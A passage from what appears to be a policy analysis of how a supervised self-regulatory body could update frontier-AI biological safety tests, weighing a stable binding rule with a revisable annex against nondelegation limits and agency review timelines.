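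| Supervised SRO, fast track | Immediate, with 60 days for the agency to suspend it | Binding meanwhile, if courts accept the procedure | Comments after the rule takes effect |
| Unsupervised body | Days | None beyond contracts and reputation | Only if the body asks |

The times are rough estimates and leave out the work of designing the test. They suggest that a supervised SRO on the slower track would still be much faster than an ordinary agency. A delay of a few months is tolerable for a test that stays useful for 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, but not for one whose answers leak every quarter.

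### A stable rule with a changing annex

Drafters can reduce the number of changes that need full review by splitting a rule into a binding rule and an annex. The binding rule would contain the parts expected to last. It might require every developer to run the current biological test, report the result, and add safeguards if the model could substantially help a trained biologist make a weapon. The annex would contain the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the score that triggers safeguards. The body's staff could then revise the annex whenever a test leaked or became too easy.

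Whether they could lawfully do so without government review probably depends on what the annex determines. Replacing 40 leaked tasks with 40 of similar difficulty barely changes developers' duties. Lowering the trigger from 50 to 30 percent could delay several models, so it changes the rule in substance even if the drafters put the number in an annex. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the Sixth Circuit's view that a private body may help an agency, but may not create the law or have "full discretion over any regulations". A body that could set the trigger by itself would come close to having that power.

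Supporters of unreviewed changes can reasonably argue that the agency would have approved the main rule, could limit what the annex may contain, and could suspend any revision. The SEC has long let minor rule changes take effect before it reviews them. Opponents could reply that a test that binds developers for 60 days has taken effect without the agency's approval. The Supreme Court's 2025 case did not settle this question, because it concerned a company whose forecasts an agency used to set a fee. Opponents of the horse-racing authority say that appeals courts already disagree about whether a private body can issue even guidance on its own.

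Requiring a quick approval would be legally safer than requiring none. The law could give a named official five working days to sign or reject each revision, and leave the old annex in force until then. Because the Supreme Court doesn't object to an agency giving its approval freely, a short review should be enough for changes to the tasks. Treating the official's silence as consent would be even faster when the agency is short of staff, but easier to challenge.

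Biological tests are also harder to open to public review, because publishing the tasks could help people cheat on the tests and could help attackers. The body could publish the scoring method and the reasons for the trigger, and show the tasks only to officials with security clearance. Those officials would be the only people outside the industry and the body who could tell whether a revision had made the test easier. If they signed every revision without reading it, the arrangement might satisfy the Constitution but would do very little to prevent capture.
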